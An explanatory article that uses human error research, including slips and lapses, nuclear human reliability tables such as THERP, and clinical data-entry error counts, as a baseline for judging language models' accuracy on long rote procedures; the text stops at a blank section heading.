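# Human error rates on long rote procedures as a baseline for machine execution

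## What it means to compare a model with a person following a procedure

A clerk copying 1,000 fields from paper forms into a database has much the same job as a language model making 1,000 prescribed additions to a running total. Each is carrying out a rote procedure, a task whose steps the worker knows in advance, so success depends on doing the steps rather than working out what to do. Neither job is hard. The clerk can read and type, and the model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, can look up a number and add it. But both can still make mistakes. The clerk might type 4715 for 4175 or skip a line. If the model adds a wrong value, every total after that is wrong too.

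Research on human error goes back more than a century and covers fields including writing, programming, industrial work and aviation, according to Panko (2008) in *Thinking is Bad*, a paper on human error for people who build spreadsheets. Research on how models carry out long procedures is only a few years old, and much of it lacks a human baseline. If a model breaks down partway through a long, simple task, how people perform on similar work should affect whether we conclude that the model never understood the task.

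A comparison between a model and a person following a procedure can address whether they make the same kinds of errors, such as skipping or repeating a step, or how low the model's error rate would have to be for its procedural work to be as reliable as a person's. These are separate questions, because a model might make fewer errors than a clerk but of kinds no clerk would make, or it might make the same kinds of errors as a clerk ten times as often.

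### Planning and execution

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying those steps out. Its example is a program that books flights, which might plan to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and airline reviews, apply any discounts, and then choose on cost and travel time. A person doing the same task can book the wrong flight because their plan left out baggage, however carefully they followed it, or because they misread a departure time while following a perfect plan. Someone who sees only the booking cannot tell which mistake the person made.

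Supplying the plan avoids this problem. Sinha and colleagues argue that models still fail on long tasks when they have the plan and all the knowledge they need, so such failures alone don't show that models can't reason. In their running-total task, the model receives a list that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn then gives it the words whose numbers it must add, so it has nothing to decide. A printed form likewise supplies a clerk's plan by fixing the order of the fields.

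Outside a designed task, following a procedure is harder to separate from deciding what to do. Sinha and colleagues note that more complex work may have several correct plans, in which case a departure from the one supplied is not necessarily an error. Similarly, a clerk who meets a date in an unexpected format, or a name that doesn't fit the box, has to decide how to handle it, so the procedure is no longer rote for that field.

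### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Psychologists drew a similar line for people decades earlier. In *Errors in Human Performance*, Donald Norman (1980) called an error a mistake if it occurred before or while a person formed an intention to act, and a slip if it occurred in carrying that intention out. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) then examined roughly 1,000 incidents, about 200 from Norman's own collection, taking the intention as given. In one incident, a person correctly planned to put the lid on the sugar bowl but put it on the coffee cup, which had an opening of the same size.

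In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason (2008) classifies errors by whether the intended act went as planned. If it did not, the error is a slip or a lapse. If it did but still failed to reach the goal, the error is probably a mistake. A *slip* is an action performed wrongly despite the right intention, and a *lapse* is a failure of memory along the way, such as forgetting a step. In Reason's medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, a nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse, and a physician who adjusts a dose with the wrong formula has made a mistake, even if the arithmetic is correct.

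Only slips and lapses are relevant to a rote procedure, because the instructions supply the intention. If an instruction sheet reverses the day and month and a clerk follows it faithfully, the records will be wrong, but the mistake is the sheet writer's and the clerk's execution was correct. However, a worker can also misread the instructions. A model that took "add the values of these words" to mean "count their letters" would be making a mistake of its own. Such a mistake tends to appear at step 1 and at every step after it, whereas a slip can first appear at step 640. Anyone testing execution therefore has to establish that the worker gets the early steps right before drawing conclusions from the later ones.

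Skipping a step and repeating one both count as sequence errors, because the worker does a step other than the one that comes next. Norman traces them to loss of activation, in which the stored pattern for an action fades before its turn comes. Reason describes how an interruption can cause both errors. A person who returns to the task believing they had got further than they had skips a step, and one who believes they had got less far repeats one.

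"Sequence error" describes what happened, while "lapse" describes why. Panko warns that the division into slips, lapses and mistakes suits researchers who watch people at work, and that its reliability on finished spreadsheets would need to be checked. The same concern applies to a model's output, which is also a finished product. If a total is too low by exactly the value of one word, the model probably skipped that word, but the total isn't enough to tell whether the cause was anything like losing its place. A finding that models err "like people" could therefore mean that the visible patterns match or that the causes do, and matching patterns are much easier to establish.

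### What to count

An error rate, which engineers call a human error probability, is the number of errors of a given kind divided by the number of opportunities to make them. The denominator is usually the source of difficulty, because the unit counted as an opportunity may be a keystroke, a data field, an item on a checklist or a move in a puzzle.

Suppose a clerk copies ten account numbers of ten digits each and gets one digit wrong. The clerk's error rate is 10% per account number but 1% per digit. If we compare the clerk's rate per account number with a model's rate per digit, a model that made the same single error would appear to have a tenth of the clerk's error rate.

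Error rates can be converted from one unit to another with some care. If digits go wrong independently, each with probability *d*, a ten-digit field is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − *d*)^10, which is 9.6% when *d* is 1%. But a clerk who swaps two neighbouring digits gets two digits wrong and only one field, so the formula overstates the field error rate when errors come in pairs. Error rates change even more with larger units. Panko puts accuracy above 99% for mechanical actions such as typing and at zero for whole documents of any real length.

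In the running total, unlike on the clerk's form, an error carries forward. Suppose the correct totals are 57, 103 and 84, and the model gives 57, 93 and 74. Its second step was wrong, but its third was right because it subtracted 19 from 93 as instructed. Marking the totals gives two errors in three, while marking the steps gives one. Sinha and colleagues mark the steps to measure step accuracy, which counts a step as correct if the change from the previous state is correct, even if that state was wrong. Their task accuracy is stricter and requires every step from the beginning to be correct. Step accuracy is the fair figure to compare with a clerk's errors per field, since a wrong entry in field 12 does not affect field 13. The consequences still differ, because a single error leaves the clerk with 999 good fields but gives the model a wrong final total.

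Some errors have no natural denominator. *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1963), written at the American weapons contractor Sandia Corporation, counts it as an error when someone omits a step, performs it wrongly, out of sequence or too late, or adds a step that should not have happened. The number of opportunities for omission is the number of steps, but there is no such number for extra steps. Repeated steps are an intermediate case, and whoever counts them has to adopt a convention, such as one chance to repeat after each step.

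People also catch some of their own errors. If a clerk types 7 and then corrects it to 1, the error does not appear in the finished database. The residual error rate is the number of errors per opportunity that remain after checking and correction. A keystroke log gives the raw rate and the finished database gives the residual rate, so two careful studies of the same office could report very different rates and mixes of errors. Norman observes that failing to do something is harder to detect than doing the wrong thing, because when both the action and the intention are gone, little remains to signal a problem. Omissions therefore probably make up a larger share of the errors that survive than of the errors that occur. A model's score on final answers gives a residual rate if the model had a chance to check its work first, and something closer to a raw rate if it had to answer at once.

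Swain cautioned that university experimenters often design tasks to produce many errors so that they can reach statistical significance with fewer subjects, and that error rates in ordinary operations are often at least a hundred times lower. People who build tests for models have a similar incentive, since a test that every model passes does little to distinguish them. The difference between a model's score on such a test and an error count from a working office therefore partly reflects how the tasks were chosen.

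### The baseline formula

Let *e* be the chance of an error at any one step. The chance of getting that step right is 1 − *e*. If what happens at one step has no bearing on the next, the chance of getting two right is (1 − *e*) × (1 − *e*), and the chance of getting *N* right in a row is

(1 − *e*)^*N*.

To find the length of task that a worker completes half the time, set this equal to 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides, which gives *N* ln(1 − *e*) = ln 0.5, and so

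*N* = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *e*).

For small error rates this is very nearly 0.69 divided by *e*. Sinha and colleagues derive the same result in terms of accuracy, *p* = 1 − *e*, and give the length for any success rate *s*, not just one half, as ln *s* / ln *p*.

| Error rate per step | Length completed half the time | Length completed 90% of the time | Chance of 1,000 correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
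| 1% | 69 steps | 10 steps | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.3% | 231 steps | 35 steps | 5% |
| 0.1% | 693 steps | 105 steps | 37% |

A worker who gets 99.9% of steps right goes, on average, ten times as many steps before the first error as one who gets 99% right. To finish all 1,000 steps without an error half the time, the clerk or the model needs an error rate of about 0.07% per step, and to do so nine times in ten it needs about 0.01%. People tend to underestimate how quickly errors accumulate. Panko reports that many people, supposing 5% of formulas to be wrong, put the chance of an error somewhere in the spreadsheet at only 15% or 20%. At that rate, the chance is already 40% with ten separate formulas and over 99% with a hundred.

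Under the formula, we should expect a worker who gets 99.7% of steps right to make a first error somewhere around step 230. That error alone does not show that the task became too difficult at that point.

All of this assumes that the steps are equally risky, that errors are independent, and that nobody recovers from an error. None of these assumptions is quite true of people, and some distort the result more than others.

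Some steps are more error-prone than others. Swain accounts for this by giving each component of an action its own probability of success, multiplying these together and subtracting the product from one to get the probability of error. In the data he uses, the chance of error from reading a clear label in large print is about 0.06% when the label has two digits and 0.12% when it has four or five. When the rates are small, the formula is still nearly accurate for unequal steps, provided *e* is the average over the steps the task actually contains. It can be badly wrong if *e* is measured on easy steps and applied to hard ones. Error rates can also change during a task. Sinha and colleagues found that the models they tested grew less accurate as the task went on. They say that people typically improve with practice, but they did not test people.

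The assumption that errors are independent is the more serious problem. Reason argues that errors are not random. They take recurrent forms, and the same situations lead different people into error. Suppose clerks average one error per 1,000 fields, but make all of their errors in the one batch in ten that they type when exhausted, where the error rate is 1%. The formula predicts that 37% of 1,000-field batches will have no errors, but about 90% will have none, and the rest will have about ten each. The average rate is the same whether errors are independent or clustered, so it cannot predict on its own how often a long task succeeds.

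The third assumption is that the first error ends the task. If a worker catches and repairs a constant share *c* of errors before they do harm, the effective error rate is *e*(1 − *c*) instead of *e*. A clerk who errs on 1% of fields and catches nine errors in ten has a residual rate of 0.1%, which raises the length completed half the time from 69 fields to 693. A model that never checks its work would need a raw error rate a tenth of the clerk's to do as well.

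## Human error probabilities used in safety engineering

Safety engineers needed values for *e* long before anyone compared people with language models. A nuclear reactor relies on pumps and valves, whose failure rates engineers can measure, and on the people who operate them. Engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate how often the operators will fail, so that a risk assessment can include human errors as well as hardware failures. Practitioners have compiled tables giving the chance that a worker will skip an item in a written procedure, misread a meter or turn the wrong switch. These tables are the closest thing to an existing human baseline for rote work, although many of their values are estimates rather than counts.

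### From weapons assembly to nuclear power

In *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Kelly and Boring (2009) date the first such analysis to the 1950s, when Sandia studied human error in aircraft weapons systems. Sandia went on to analyse the manufacture and handling of nuclear weapons. An early Sandia Corporation report extended L. W. Rook's method for reducing human error in industrial production. According to its foreword, few people had yet published work on numerically estimating how much human errors degrade a system.

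The nuclear power industry took up the approach in the 1970s. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators misunderstood what their reactor was doing. A backup system was also unavailable at first because people had failed to restore it, according to *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course* (Boring and Gertman, 2016), a later version of the NRC course. A worker can cause this simpler kind of failure just by forgetting the last step of a maintenance job.

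The most widely used method has been the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Parts of it appeared in WASH-1400, a 1975 study of reactor risk. A draft of Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* set out the method in 1980, and a revised edition followed in 1983.

### How THERP builds an estimate

*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) includes a complete worked example of the method. In the example, operators follow a written emergency procedure while a reactor loses coolant through a small leak. Their tasks include monitoring the coolant's pressure and temperature, starting to cool the reactor down, and responding when the water level in a storage tank falls to six feet.

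The analyst first splits the work into actions small enough to match an entry in the handbook's tables, such as reading one meter or choosing one switch. Here, this gives 27 possible errors in the control room. How finely to split the work depends partly on how the worker sees it. Another operator adjusts equipment on three levels of the plant, and Bell and Swain concluded from interviews that operators think of the work on each level as a single task. They therefore count three opportunities for omission, one per level, regardless of the number of valves.

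The analyst then looks up a nominal human error probability (HEP) for each action, which is the chance of error under ordinary conditions. Bell and Swain use these values from the 1983 handbook:

| Error | Nominal HEP |
|---|---|
| Omitting an item from a long written procedure without check-off | 0.01 |
| Omitting one of three tasks given as a spoken instruction | 0.01 |
| Misreading a number on a digital display | 0.001 |
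| Misreading a number on an analogue meter | 0.003 |
| Misreading a number on a chart recorder | 0.006 |
| Misreading a number on a graph | 0.01 |
| Choosing the wrong switch among similar ones told apart only by labels | 0.003 |
| Choosing the wrong switch among ones grouped by function | 0.001 |
| Missing one of ten alarms that are sounding together | 0.05 |

An operator following a long procedure without checkboxes has a 1% chance of omitting any given item. The emergency procedure counts as long because it has more than ten steps. Bell and Swain analyse fewer than ten of those steps, but they still use the value for a long list because the operator has to follow the whole procedure. The chance of omission is the same whatever the item asks for, so forgetting to monitor the pressure and forgetting to secure a damper both have a probability of 0.01. Reading errors, however, depend on the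 equipment and are ten times as likely with a graph as with a digital display.

Each of these values is usually the median of a range. Dividing it by its *error factor* gives the 5th percentile, and multiplying it gives the 95th. The error factor for omissions is 3, so the entry of 0.01 represents a range from about 0.003 to 0.03. The handbook uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the probability follows a bell curve and the mean is higher than the median. If the error factor is *F*, the standard deviation of the logarithm is σ = ln *F* / 1.645, and the mean is the median multiplied by exp(σ²/2). This multiplier is about 2.7 for an error factor of 10 and 1.25 for an error factor of 3, which makes the average omission rate 1.25%. The mean is the appropriate value for estimating the expected number of errors across many workplaces.

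Next, the analyst adjusts for *performance shaping factors*, the features of a person or situation that make errors more or less likely. The nominal values assume qualified staff with at least six months in their present jobs, adequate light and comfort, and no unusual stress. Because the example is an emergency, Bell and Swain double the HEPs for step-by-step actions and multiply by five the HEPs for tasks that require more continuous attention, such as monitoring. The chance of omitting a step rises from 0.01 to 0.02, and the chance of misreading the pressure chart rises from 0.006 to 0.03. The operator outside the control room also has to wear protective clothing, which doubles the chance of an omission again, to 0.04. Bell and Swain concede that this much doubling may be too pessimistic for some analyses.

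Bell and Swain judge that a second operator, who is in the control room but busy giving instructions by telephone, will catch about half of the first operator's errors. By their formula, the second operator has a 0.51 chance of missing an omission, so the chance that an omission occurs and goes uncaught is 0.02 × 0.51, or 0.0102. This reduction almost exactly offsets the doubling for stress.

The analyst arranges the results in an *event tree*, a diagram that forks at each action, with success on the left and failure on the right. Multiplying the success probabilities down the left edge gives the chance that every action succeeds. This is the baseline formula with a different *e* at each step.

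In the example, the engineer responsible for the plant's systems decides that only nine of the 27 errors would contribute to a system failure and 16 would not, and sets two aside for separate study. The probability of avoiding all nine is 0.918, so the operators fail 8.2% of the time. The largest contributor is misreading the graph, with a probability of 2.6%, followed by misreading the pressure chart at 1.5%. Three possible omissions contribute about 1% each. A test that marks a model wrong for any departure from its instructions is stricter, because it would count all 27 errors.

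Analysts assess other kinds of recovery last, since they can skip this step if the risk is already small enough without it. An operator who forgets to respond to the tank level may still notice an alarm. With ten alarms sounding, the chance of missing it is 0.05, which cuts the chance of an uncorrected omission from about 0.01 to 0.0005. Overall success rises only from 91.8% to 92.7%, because the alarm affects only one action. Replacing the chart recorder with a digital meter and redrawing the graph would raise success to 95.8%.

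### Dependence and the value of a checker

A second person is most useful when their errors have nothing to do with the first person's. THERP has five levels of dependence, from none to complete. Let *N* be the chance that the second person would fail if the two were independent. Boring and Gertman give these formulas for the chance that the second person fails when the first already has:

| Dependence | Chance of a second failure | When *N* = 0.003 |
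|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.003 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.05 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.15 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

The three middle formulas are weighted averages of complete dependence and independence. Under low dependence, the second person is certain to repeat the failure one time in 20 and is independent the other 19 times, which gives (1/20) × 1 + (19/20) × *N*. When *N* is small, the first term makes up nearly all of the result, so the second person's care makes little difference. Adding a second person therefore reduces the overall failure probability by at most a factor of 20 under low dependence, seven under moderate dependence and two under high dependence.

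If two people each fail three times in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will fail nine times in a million. Under low dependence, this rises to about 160 times in a million, and under high dependence to about 1,500. Assuming that a checker is independent can understate the rate of errors that remain after checking by more than a hundredfold. The same concern applies when one copy of a model checks another.

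Bell and Swain say that choosing the level of dependence requires a careful study of the situation and that no fixed rules exist. An analyst who finds some dependence, but cannot say that it is close to zero or complete, assigns the moderate level. Since the low and high levels differ tenfold, two analysts who read the same situation differently could reach very different results from identical HEPs.

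One person's successive actions can also be dependent. The emergency procedure mentions four similar valve switches in one place, and Bell and Swain assume that an operator who forgets one will forget all four. The formulas cover only cases where one failure makes another more likely. If an error sets off a warning that makes the operator more careful, the next error becomes less likely, and the analyst has to estimate that effect separately.

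Some methods replace this judgement with a fixed value. The Accident Sequence Evaluation Program (ASEP), a simpler version of THERP that Swain developed in the 1980s, uses a probability of 0.1 that a recovery fails, for example that a checker misses an error.

### A 20-item procedure

Suppose a technician follows a written procedure with 20 items under ordinary conditions, without check-off. According to the handbook, the chance of omitting each item is 0.01. If omissions are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

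The handbook has separate values for procedures with check-off. For illustration, suppose that ticking off each item reduces the chance of omitting it to 0.003. The chance of at least one omission then falls to 5.8%. A second person who checks the list afterwards might miss one omission in ten, as ASEP assumes, or half of them if they trust the technician, as under high dependence.

| Chance of at least one uncorrected omission | No checker | Checker misses half | Checker misses one in ten |
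|---|---|---|---|
| No check-off (0.01 per item) | 18% | 10% | 2.0% |
| Check-off (0.003 per item) | 5.8% | 3.0% | 0.6% |

With these figures, ticking off items reduces omissions more than adding a checker who misses half of them, but less than adding one who misses only a tenth. People omit something from a 20-item list 18% of the time under the worst arrangement in the table and 0.6% of the time under the best, about a 30-fold difference, so an error rate means little without a description of how the people work.

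The uncertainty about a single arrangement is also wide. With neither check-off nor a checker, the probability of omitting at least one item on the list ranges from 6.5% at the 5th percentile of the HEP to 46% at the 95th. Doubling the HEP for stress raises the central estimate from 18% to 33%. If the 20 items form five groups of four, and a technician who forgets one item in a group forgets them all, the list has only five separate chances of omission. Without the stress adjustment, grouping lowers the probability of any omission from 18% to 4.9%, but each omission now involves four items, so the average number of omitted items stays at 0.2.

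### How other methods compare

The NRC uses a simplified method called SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human). It starts with an HEP of 0.001 for carrying out an action or 0.01 for diagnosing a problem, then applies a multiplier for each of eight performance shaping factors, including stress, training and the quality of the procedures. For an action, incomplete procedures multiply the HEP by 20 and missing ones by 50. Kelly and Boring give the example of restoring a plant's supply of service water with barely enough time (a factor of 10), under high stress (2), when the task is highly complex (5). The HEP is then 0.001 × 10 × 2 × 5, or 0.1. Simple multiplication can produce a probability above one, so the method includes a correction for cases with several adverse factors.

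SPAR-H's value of 0.001 for an action is a tenth of THERP's 0.01 for an omission, but the two values have different denominators, so the gap does not show that people are ten times as reliable. SPAR-H does not require the analyst to split a task, and one of Boring and Gertman's examples of an action is lining up valves, which may involve many separate items. ASEP has a basic HEP of 0.03, which is deliberately cautious because its users do less detailed work.

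A method from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) estimates the probability that someone following a procedure will miss a step. Analysts ask whether the instruction is a separate numbered step, whether the reader is following more than one procedure at once, whether the step stands out on the page, and whether all crews use place-keeping aids such as ticks. The answers lead to one of nine paths, with probabilities from 0.001 to 0.1. The method also estimates the probability of misinterpreting an instruction, which ranges from negligible to 0.06 depending on whether the wording is clear, the instruction is complete and the crew has trained on that step.

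Like THERP, the 1986 method HEART starts by matching the task to a predefined description and then adjusts the error probability for the conditions. Kelly and Boring group the two methods for that reason and contrast them with SPAR-H, which computes its result mainly from the shaping factors.

Agreement among these methods would be weak evidence that their numbers are right. ASEP is a simplified version of THERP, SPAR-H's HEPs come from THERP, and EPRI adapted some of its values from THERP. If THERP's omission value was three times too high, several of the others could be too high for the same reason.

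### Where the numbers came from

According to Kelly and Boring, THERP's values come from expert estimates and from data on reactor control rooms, bomb building and chemical processing. Bell and Swain say that most of the handbook's HEPs are extrapolated from work outside nuclear plants that requires similar behaviour. They argue that reading a meter in a chemical plant and reading one in a reactor may differ little except in the name of the facility. This argument is reasonable for skipped items and misread numbers, and it helps anyone who wants to apply the values to clerical work. However, the extrapolation also required someone to decide which tasks were similar and how far to adjust the data.

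The uncertainty ranges are even less reliable than the probabilities themselves. Bell and Swain describe the bounds as subjective judgements that should not be taken for statistical confidence limits. An error factor of 3 is therefore a judgement about how much workplaces and people differ, and the true range might be narrower or wider.

Kelly and Boring warn that experts may be poor at expressing what they know as a probability, that they often disagree, and that one strong personality can sway a group. Two experts might also agree about how hard a task is but give different numbers because they use the scale differently. The NRC sponsored a test of two methods meant to avoid these problems, in which experts either compared tasks in pairs or estimated the probabilities directly.

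In the 1980s, EPRI's Operator Reliability Experiments used simulators to test whether a crew's chance of failing to respond depends on how much time it has. The crews came from six nuclear plants, three for each of the two main American reactor designs. Researchers observed 117 human interactions and gathered more than 1,000 data points. Boring and Gertman report that the results supported a strong relationship with time when time was limited, but did not support the other factors the researchers had considered. The relationship also appeared to differ between the two reactor designs.

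These experiments, however, left the omission values, which matter most for rote procedures, largely untested. They measured whether crews responded in time, and EPRI's method uses THERP for the part of a task in which operators carry out their decision. Boring and Gertman stress that the resulting curves show the probability of no response, which is not an HEP. They also question how representative the actions were, and say that the method is too optimistic for tasks without a tight time limit.

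Even a study aimed at omissions would need to be large. If the true rate is 0.1%, there is a 37% chance of seeing no errors in 1,000 opportunities. An observer who saw none could only conclude with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 0.3%. Researchers can easily gather thousands of opportunities from a language model, but every session in a reactor simulator needs a trained crew.

Kelly and Boring say that THERP validates as well as or better than any other technique. That helps an engineer choose a method, but THERP's values could still be several times too high or too low. The course's instructors tell students to expect HEPs between 0.001 and 0.01 for average performance, and between 0.00001 and 0.0001 for exceptionally good performance. They consider it unrealistic to keep lowering the estimates in the hope that people will be as reliable as hardware.

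A more basic objection is to the idea that a standard action has a standard error probability. ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis) assumes that highly trained staff with detailed procedures seldom fail at random or simply miss a step. They usually fail when the situation is unfamiliar, the procedure does not fit it, or some other unusual combination of circumstances makes error likely. On this view, an HEP averages over many occasions when error is unlikely and a few when it is likely, as with the exhausted clerk's batches.

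ATHEANA's point is strongest for serious accidents in plants with several layers of protection. It does not show that skipped steps are rare overall, because people and alarms catch many of them before they cause harm. Kelly and Boring note that workers often check and correct themselves without prompting. Someone studying accidents would therefore see few simple omissions even if operators made them every day.

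To strengthen its methods, the NRC has since worked with EPRI to develop the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS), which Xing, Parry and colleagues described in 2017. In a draft on its companion database, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra say that many older methods lacked a strong basis in data, and that the resulting uncertainty has sometimes been large enough to make regulatory decisions less reliable.

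The database sorts error data into 27 tables. The data come from nuclear operations and simulators, work in other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgement. Three tables give base error probabilities by how familiar the situation is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. Another 17 give weights for conditions such as noise, fatigue, time pressure and interruptions. One table gives the lowest error probabilities that people achieve, which is the kind of figure needed for a simple procedure under good conditions. Others cover dependence and recovery. This arrangement lets an analyst trace a number to its source more easily than in THERP, although some of the data are still expert judgement rather than measurements.

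### Using a tabulated HEP as a baseline

The THERP values can serve as a rough guide to how often trained workers omit an item from a list of moderate length. For a long procedure without check-off, the handbook gives a range of about 0.3% to 3%. A model that skips 0.5% of its items falls within that range, one that skips 10% is clearly worse, and one that skips 0.01% is clearly better. A difference between 0.5% and 1% should not count for or against a model, because the human figure is not precise enough.

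The human and model conditions also have to match. A nominal HEP is a raw rate, so the comparable model result is its first attempt. An instruction to mark each item as complete gives a model something like a check-off column, so the comparable human value is the HEP for a procedure with check-off.

Applying 0.01 to a list of 1,000 items extends it well beyond the procedures that the handbook's users had in mind. It also means treating item 900 as no riskier than item 9, because the HEP for an omission is a single average for the whole list. That average cannot show whether people tire, improve with practice or settle into a rhythm, so it cannot establish whether a model that deteriorates over a long task is unusual. It also does not distinguish a person who skips occasional single items from one who skips a whole page.

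The omission tables also give no human rate for repeating a step by mistake. Bell and Swain say that analysts usually ask whether a worker followed each instruction correctly, and only occasionally consider actions that the procedure did not call for. An operator who closes the same valve twice may do no harm, and a risk assessment can often ignore it, but repeating a step does matter when keeping a running total.

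## Error counts from clerical work, hand calculation and checklists

Many of the engineers' values are judgements about how often trained people make mistakes, but for some kinds of routine work, people have counted the errors. Clinical researchers compare their databases with the original paper forms, mathematicians recompute old tables of logarithms, and an observer behind airline pilots can record each checklist item they skip. These counts still depend on what the counter treated as the right answer (the reference standard) and on whether anyone had already corrected the work.

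### Copying data from forms

The largest collection of counts comes from clinical research, where staff move patients' data into databases. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, reviewed 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008 and pooled the error rates from 84 of them after removing outliers. They counted errors per field inspected.

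| Method | Pooled error rate | 95% confidence interval | Lowest and highest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double entry | 0.14% | 0.08% to 0.20% | 0.04% and 0.33% |
| Single entry | 0.29% | 0.24% to 0.35% | 0.04% and 6.5% |
| Optical scanning | 0.74% | 0.21% to 1.60% | 0.02% and 3.6% |
| Medical record abstraction | 6.57% | 5.51% to 7.72% | 0.7% and 27.8% |

In single entry, one person types the contents of a structured form into the database. In double entry, two people type the same form separately and a third settles any differences. In optical scanning, software does most of the reading. In medical record abstraction, someone reads a patient's chart and picks out the values needed for the study.

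The narrow intervals around the pooled rates describe only uncertainty about the average. Among offices that used single entry, the worst had more than 100 times the error rate of the best.

Double entry halves the pooled error rate, from 0.29% of fields to 0.14%, or 1,400 in a million. If the two clerks' errors were independent, both would get the same field wrong only about eight times in a million. Part of the gap is probably because the single-entry and double-entry rates come from different offices. Two clerks can also misread bad handwriting in the same way, and the person who settles a difference between them can choose the wrong value.

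These are mostly residual rates, because clerks fixed some errors as they typed and some systems flagged implausible values during entry.

Some of the studies compared the database with the medical record, others with an earlier copy of the data, and others with a repeat interview or test. Most of the papers simply reported an error rate alongside the results of a clinical study. Garza and colleagues expect the published rates to be biased low, partly because researchers are more likely to report a good rate than a bad one. A model that matches the 0.29% figure may therefore be somewhat more accurate than an ordinary office.

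In *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms*, Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012) processed the same forms in several ways rather than comparing different offices. They used 398 questionnaires, made up almost entirely of tick-box questions, from 200 Danish hip-replacement patients. Among 21,608 boxes, single entry produced eight errors (0.037%) and double entry produced one (0.005%). The difference was statistically significant, although it rests on nine errors.

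These rates look better than they are because Paulsen and colleagues count every possible answer as a field. A question with five boxes counts as five opportunities for error, even though the clerk enters one answer. The same eight errors amount to 0.17% of questions and 2% of questionnaires. The rate per question is the appropriate comparison for the pooled 0.29%.

Some of the patients also rated their health from 0 to 100 and wrote the number by hand. Single entry produced two errors in these 99 ratings, or 2%, and double entry produced one. A higher rate is plausible because clerks can misread handwriting, but with only two errors the 95% interval for single entry runs from 0.25% to 7.1%. Paulsen and colleagues checked the original form only when the methods disagreed, so they would have missed any error common to single entry, double entry and the scanner, though a scanner and a typist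 seem unlikely to make the same error often.

### Four sites with the same forms

*Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* (Shaffer, Doumbia and colleagues, 2018) reports error rates from four sites in a malaria study in Mali, Senegal and The Gambia. The sites used the same forms and software. At each site, two clerks typed the paper forms without seeing each other's entries. The software listed the differences, and a supervisor resolved them by looking at the form. Across the four sites, this process found 46,190 errors in 5.47 million variables, or 0.84%.

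The rates at individual sites ranged from 0.015% to 2.12%, a factor of more than 140. Shaffer and colleagues also give the number of participants whose data contained at least one error, so readers can check whether the errors were independent. Each participant had between about 700 and 1,000 variables, so typing one participant's data was a long rote procedure. The last two columns below are calculated from the published counts using the baseline formula and simple division.

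| Site | Errors per variable | Participants with any error | Expected if errors were independent | Errors per affected participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambissara, The Gambia | 0.015% | 8% | 13% | 1.7 |
| Madina Fall, Senegal | 0.027% | 17% | 19% | 1.3 |
| Dangassa, Mali | 1.5% | 44% | over 99.9% | 35 |
| Dioro, Mali | 2.1% | 44% | over 99.9% | 33 |

In Senegal and The Gambia, errors were spread across participants almost as they would be if each occurred independently. In Mali, more than half of the participants had no errors, while the rest had over 30 each. Scattered typing slips would not produce that pattern. A single lapse, such as leaving out a page or typing one person's form under another's number, would create dozens of errors. So would two clerks recording missing answers differently. Shaffer and colleagues do not report the cause, but they mention that the Malian sites at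 first had to enter data offline because the internet connection was slow, which may or may not have contributed.

If each affected participant represents about one lapse, the sites differ much less than their error rates suggest, because the share of participants affected varies by a factor of less than six. The same caution applies to counting a model's errors, since 30 wrong entries in a row could come from 30 separate errors or from a single one, such as losing its place.

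Shaffer and colleagues report an error rate of 0% after correction, but this only means that no disagreements between the two clerks remained. If both clerks typed the same wrong value, the software did not list it. The rates before correction count disagreements that either clerk could have caused, so each clerk's own error rate was probably about half the published one.

### Finding data in medical records

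The pooled error rate for abstraction is about 23 times the rate for single entry. Both jobs end with a person typing a value into a field, and the difference comes from the work before the typing. If a study needs the date treatment began, a clerk with a completed form copies the date in box 12. An abstractor may find that a doctor ordered the drug on Monday, the pharmacy supplied it on Tuesday and a nurse gave the first dose on Wednesday, and then has to decide which date counts as the start of treatment. If the correct date is Wednesday, an abstractor who chooses Monday makes an error even if they type Monday's date correctly.

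The reference standard is also weaker, because checking an abstracted value usually requires a second person to reread the chart, and that person may interpret it differently. Garza and colleagues had a mild version of this problem in their own review, since finding error counts in published papers is itself a kind of abstraction. When their reviewer reread a tenth of the papers at least a year later, reliability was 97% for the number of fields but only 85% for the number of errors.

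Better instructions can remove some of the judgement from record abstraction. *Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of newborns with opioid withdrawal at 30 American sites. Its guidelines specified where in the chart to find each value, with second and third places to look if the first was empty. Staff trained on these guidelines and abstracted about 1,800 cases. A formal quality check of more than 200 cases found errors in 1.04% to 2.57% of fields, depending on which fields go into the denominator. Some of the errors came from ambiguities in the guidelines, which the team then rewrote.

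Training and guidelines may not account for the whole improvement over 6.57%, because the earlier studies collected different data from different charts. Still, the improvement is what we would expect if abstraction becomes more like copying once someone has specified where to look. The pooled abstraction rate is a reasonable baseline for a model that has to find values in a long, untidy document, but it is far too lenient for one that receives a form with labelled fields.

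### Typing and spreadsheet formulas

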